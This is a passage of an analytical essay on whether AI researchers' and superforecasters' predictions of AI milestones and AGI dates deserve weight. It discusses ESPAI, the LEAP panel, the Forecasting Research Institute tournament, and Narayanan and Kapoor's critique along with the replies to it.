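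Most of the 2022 and 2023 forecasts are in this position. In 2023, respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The tasks they expected by 2028 included building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). Both already look feasible. The evaluator METR reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks, largely in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But early success on two software tasks is weak evidence about the forecasts for laundry and surgery.

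Levermore's method avoids the problem by fixing the list of tasks and the date, then counting failures as well as successes. It has a smaller bias in the other direction, because it probably counts some feasible tasks as failures. A task is "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of trying, but perhaps none of them is interested enough in some tasks, such as Angry Birds, to try. Levermore could count only what laboratories had done in public.

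### Experts against superforecasters

Experts can be compared with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. On those questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

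Experts and superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Four of the questions concerned AI's results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

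The experts' more accurate AI forecasts may not mean that they understood AI better. Experts who tend to expect rapid progress in their own field will do well if it happens to move fast, and four AI questions are too few to separate that tendency from real insight. In the same tournament, experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, where their optimism made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50.

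The tournament does offer some support for ESPAI's practice of combining answers. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, though it still did not beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. Accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risks, so it is little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to believe.

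### What the LEAP panel expects

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, whereas ESPAI mostly surveys new authors each time. LEAP's experts are also a broader group. Of the 277 who took part in its *Wave 2* (2025), 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks, so fewer than half were computer scientists or industry professionals.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the dates the panel gave for AGI in April and May 2026. Here AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert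 gave a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread because it applies only if AGI happens at all. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Since they put the 75% point at 2065, their unconditional 50% date would fall somewhere in the late 2050s. That is around a decade later than ESPAI's 2047, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, and the panel answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The panel's broader membership may explain part of the difference. The form of the question may too, because panelists had to predict when their colleagues would agree that AGI exists, and agreement could lag behind the technology. After a reader objected to how its *Introducing LEAP* post had reported an earlier question of this kind, the institute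 corrected both the post and the underlying report.

Superforecasters no longer expect advanced AI later than experts do. They did in the 2022 tournament, for which *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median date of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. However, only nine of those experts specialised in AI, and the question was different.

AI came close to one of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 before the spring survey closed. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success was 1.5 hours long, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

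## Arguments over whether AI researchers' forecasts deserve weight

AI experts and superforecasters now give similar dates for AGI, but they could both still be guessing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on guesses about existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Their essay discusses AGI timing only briefly, and only some of its arguments about existential risk apply to timing forecasts.

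### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it owes an explanation to the people who lose out, unlike someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby. If the government's reason is a probability, the forecaster has to be able to say where the number came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three possible sources.

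One basis for a forecast is a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency gives a starting estimate. Insurers price a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and they can tolerate a 20% change in the estimate from using a different dataset. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is relevant to the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

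A forecaster can also work from a model of how the event would come about, as scientists do successfully for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance, which are the unknowns with AI.

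The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's own judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had spent months trying to persuade each other and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

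### Why a track record doesn't help with rare events

A good enough record might justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain an estimate, but not on an unrelated question. For example, a record of predicting elections well is no reason to believe the same person's forecast that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that, for very unlikely events, accuracy scores can't separate good forecasters from bad ones.

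Their example has two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. This floor is denoted ε, so ε = 0.01.

G is wrong only about events less likely than the floor, which make up a fraction ε of all events. G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by roughly ε² on those events, and therefore by roughly ε³, or one in a million, over all events. The scores have a variance of about 0.1, so luck shifts the average over N events by about √(0.1/N). For F to be 95% likely to have the better average, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion events. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, penalizes G's error more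 heavily but still needs around 1/ε⁴ events, or a hundred million.

Those totals assume that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, chance affects their scores equally wherever their forecasts agree, and roughly 100,000 events would be enough under either score. No individual forecaster is likely to have a record that long, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates run too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief.

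### Their remarks on surveys, and what they want instead

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers as a notable attempt to get better estimates by combining many people's forecasts. They note that critics have faulted it for "serious methodological limitations including non-response bias", but they think it matters more that combining forecasts needn't improve them if most forecasters share the same biases. They write that "simply surveying a bunch of researchers and presenting aggregate numbers is misinformative", and that policymakers should ignore the results, but they praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning.

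Critics are right that averaging 2,778 people's forecasts removes only some errors. Independent errors largely cancel, but if everyone is ten years too early for the same reason, the average will be ten years too early as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase existential risk.

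### Which steps apply to AGI dates

The reference-class problem does apply, since nobody has built AGI before, and so does the lack of a reliable model. The weak modelling that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise is about AGI itself. Several researchers have estimated the computing power AGI would need by assuming that it is roughly what the human brain uses. Grace and colleagues list the median dates from five models of when general human-level or transformative AI will arrive: 2052, 2064, two dates after 2100, and one after 3000. The gap between the results of ESPAI's own questions looks modest by comparison.

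The argument about rare events mostly doesn't apply, because a 50% date isn't a claim about a tiny probability, and people can check the dates of many milestones on the way to AGI. Suppose each task on a list has a 70% chance of being feasible by a certain year, and one forecaster says 70% every time while another says 50%. After about 60 independent tasks, the forecaster who said 70% has a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. ESPAI's list of 39 tasks is fairly close to that number, although AI tasks aren't independent, because one advance in language models can make several feasible at once.

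Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call milestone forecasts "more achievable and meaningful" than existential-risk forecasts, and say that skill at predicting past milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones. But they have doubts about AGI as a milestone. When they wrote, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

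HLMI is demanding enough to matter, but no short list of tasks can represent "every task". A researcher could correctly forecast the laundry, StarCraft and Putnam competition milestones and still misjudge how much work remains after them. Accuracy on the scored milestones is therefore some evidence about the reliability of HLMI forecasts, but much better evidence about forecasts for other narrow tasks.

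Selection bias could also make forecast dates too early, but the forecasts scored so far show little sign of this. The 2016 task forecasts were about right on average when Levermore scored them, and experts in the 2022 tournament expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

### Researchers as forecasters

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasting for two decades, on how poorly subject-matter experts forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the same line of research when they say that trained forecasters' estimates are better than AI experts', if anyone must rely on either.

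The research Narayanan and Kapoor describe shows that forecasting training works in fields such as geopolitics. That finding may not carry over to AI, where the 2022 tournament's experts did better than its superforecasters on the few questions with answers. Tetlock thinks that even a new kind of event can be forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him saying that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation or a state's withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI is far less like anything in the past. AGI falls somewhere in between, because nobody has built it but people have automated many tasks.

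Grace and colleagues argue that researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, which puts them "among the best-positioned" to make educated guesses. This is a modest claim, since the best-positioned people could still be badly wrong. Respondents to the HLMI question need less knowledge outside their field because they are told to ignore adoption and assume no major disruption to science. But investment and the supply of chips can still change the date, and a machine-learning researcher may not know much about either.

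### Whether to ask for predictions at all

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to the kind of question ESPAI asks. They say such questions treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that this "probabilistic, predictive and expert framing" reveals little about researchers' diversity or uncertainty. They would rather ask researchers to reflect on their own field. They draw on the sociology of technology, which suggests that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed.

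O'Donovan and colleagues put this into practice in the summer of 2024 with a survey that got 4,260 usable responses from 99,516 invitations. That is the 4% response rate AI Impacts quotes; O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. When they asked respondents what single thing worried them most about AI, only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, while 11% concerned malicious use and 9% misinformation. They conclude that researchers see AI as "normal" in the sense of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species.

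The 3% figure is consistent with ESPAI, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. The ESPAI respondents seem to have done much the same. When they rated 11 worrying scenarios in 2023, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it warranted substantial or extreme concern.

ESPAI respondents answer in probabilities, and the published data show how far apart they are, so the charge that the survey hides uncertainty is overstated, at least for dates. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked for a prediction themselves. When they asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed, but the question neither defined AGI nor gave a date, so the forecast can never be checked. Their objection is stronger against ESPAI's choice of topics, because its main questions mostly fix the topics in advance, while an open question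 lets respondents say what they think matters.

### Replies from people who defend forecasts

Katja Grace answers this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, without naming Narayanan and Kapoor. Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable but gives two reasons to collect them anyway.

People have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The surveys disprove this, whether or not the respondents are good at forecasting. In 2023, 2,704 people answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and 58% of them, about 1,570 researchers, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Even if every non-respondent disagreed with them, they would be 8.5% of the people the survey reached.

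Grace's other reason is that policy already depends on guesses. A government that decides not to prepare for AGI is assuming that it will come late or do little harm, even if no official has written down a probability. The estimates of many fairly well-informed people may be better than the unspoken assumptions of whoever is in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments should choose policies that work under many assumptions. That reduces the need for a date but doesn't remove it, because some policies, such as retraining a workforce, make more sense if there are 30 years to carry them out than if there are three.

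Molly Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) replies to the essay by name. Hickman, who then worked at Metaculus, argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers are clearer than words such as "unlikely", which people understand in very different ways. Hickman also complains that Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk "negligible". This is a little unfair, because they say only that policies should help even if the risk is negligible.

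Numbers also let people see how a forecast changes. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their forecast had reached 45% by January 28 and rose to 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on February 24. ESPAI can also show such changes. A 13-year shift in the HLMI date is informative about opinion even if 2047 is a poor forecast. However, the Ukraine forecast had a known result within months, and HLMI may not have one for decades.

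Hickman's last argument, that stated probabilities put forecasters' reputations at stake, applies less well to ESPAI. The survey publishes answers anonymously and mostly invites new authors each time, so respondents don't build up public track records.

Another objection is that doubts about forecasts also apply to the sceptics' own predictions. A reader commenting on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could distrust all estimates of the risk and still be confident that restricting AI would increase it. The blogger Scott Alexander had already described a related mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a criticism of the economist Tyler Cowen. The mistake is to reason that because nobody can predict what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander says people made it for years about AI timelines, and points out that things sometimes happen soon even when nobody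 knows when they will happen.

In partial defence, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so high estimates need more justification than low ones. They also accept that one-off events can have probabilities, as Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, but object to the quality of these particular estimates. The burden-of-proof argument is weak for AGI dates, because an early date doesn't restrict anyone by itself, and a school system that wrongly plans for a late one can also do harm. If the surveys are too unreliable to show that AGI is near, they can't show that it is decades away either.

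By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argued that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it. These views don't rule out an early HLMI date, because HLMI is about feasibility, not adoption.

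### Forecast, opinion poll or open question

People use these surveys for different purposes. A pension fund that plans around human-level machines arriving in 2047 uses ESPAI as a forecast. A journalist who writes that AI researchers expect such machines by then uses it as a measure of opinion in the field. A legislator who hears a witness say that no serious researcher expects them within 20 years might use it as evidence that the question is open.

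| Objection | As a forecast | As a measure of opinion | As evidence that the question is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No good reference class or model | Serious | Irrelevant | Supports this use |
| Researchers are not trained forecasters | Serious, though milestone scores help | Irrelevant | Minor |
| Non-respondents may think differently | Uncertain | Serious | Minor |
| Wording changes the date | Serious | Serious | Minor |
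| Prediction questions impose a topic | Minor | Serious for priorities, less so for dates | Minor |

Non-response matters less than critics often assume when a survey is used as a forecast. A pension fund using the survey wants the most accurate date, which may not be the average view of all AI researchers. If the people who ignore the survey have thought less about AI progress, their absence could even improve the forecast. Non-response is a bigger problem for a journalist reporting what researchers think, because the report is wrong if the 85% who did not respond think something else.

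The legislator's use needs the least from the survey. Of the 875 people who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI in the 2023 survey, about half put it within 20 years and about half put it 20 or more years away, so several hundred recently published researchers were on each side, whatever the non-respondents think. Narayanan and Kapoor do not really object to this use. They write that if risk estimates only signal that some experts think the danger significant, "so be it". But they doubt that numbers help even there, because people read the same number so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% chance of AI catastrophe as techno-optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower.
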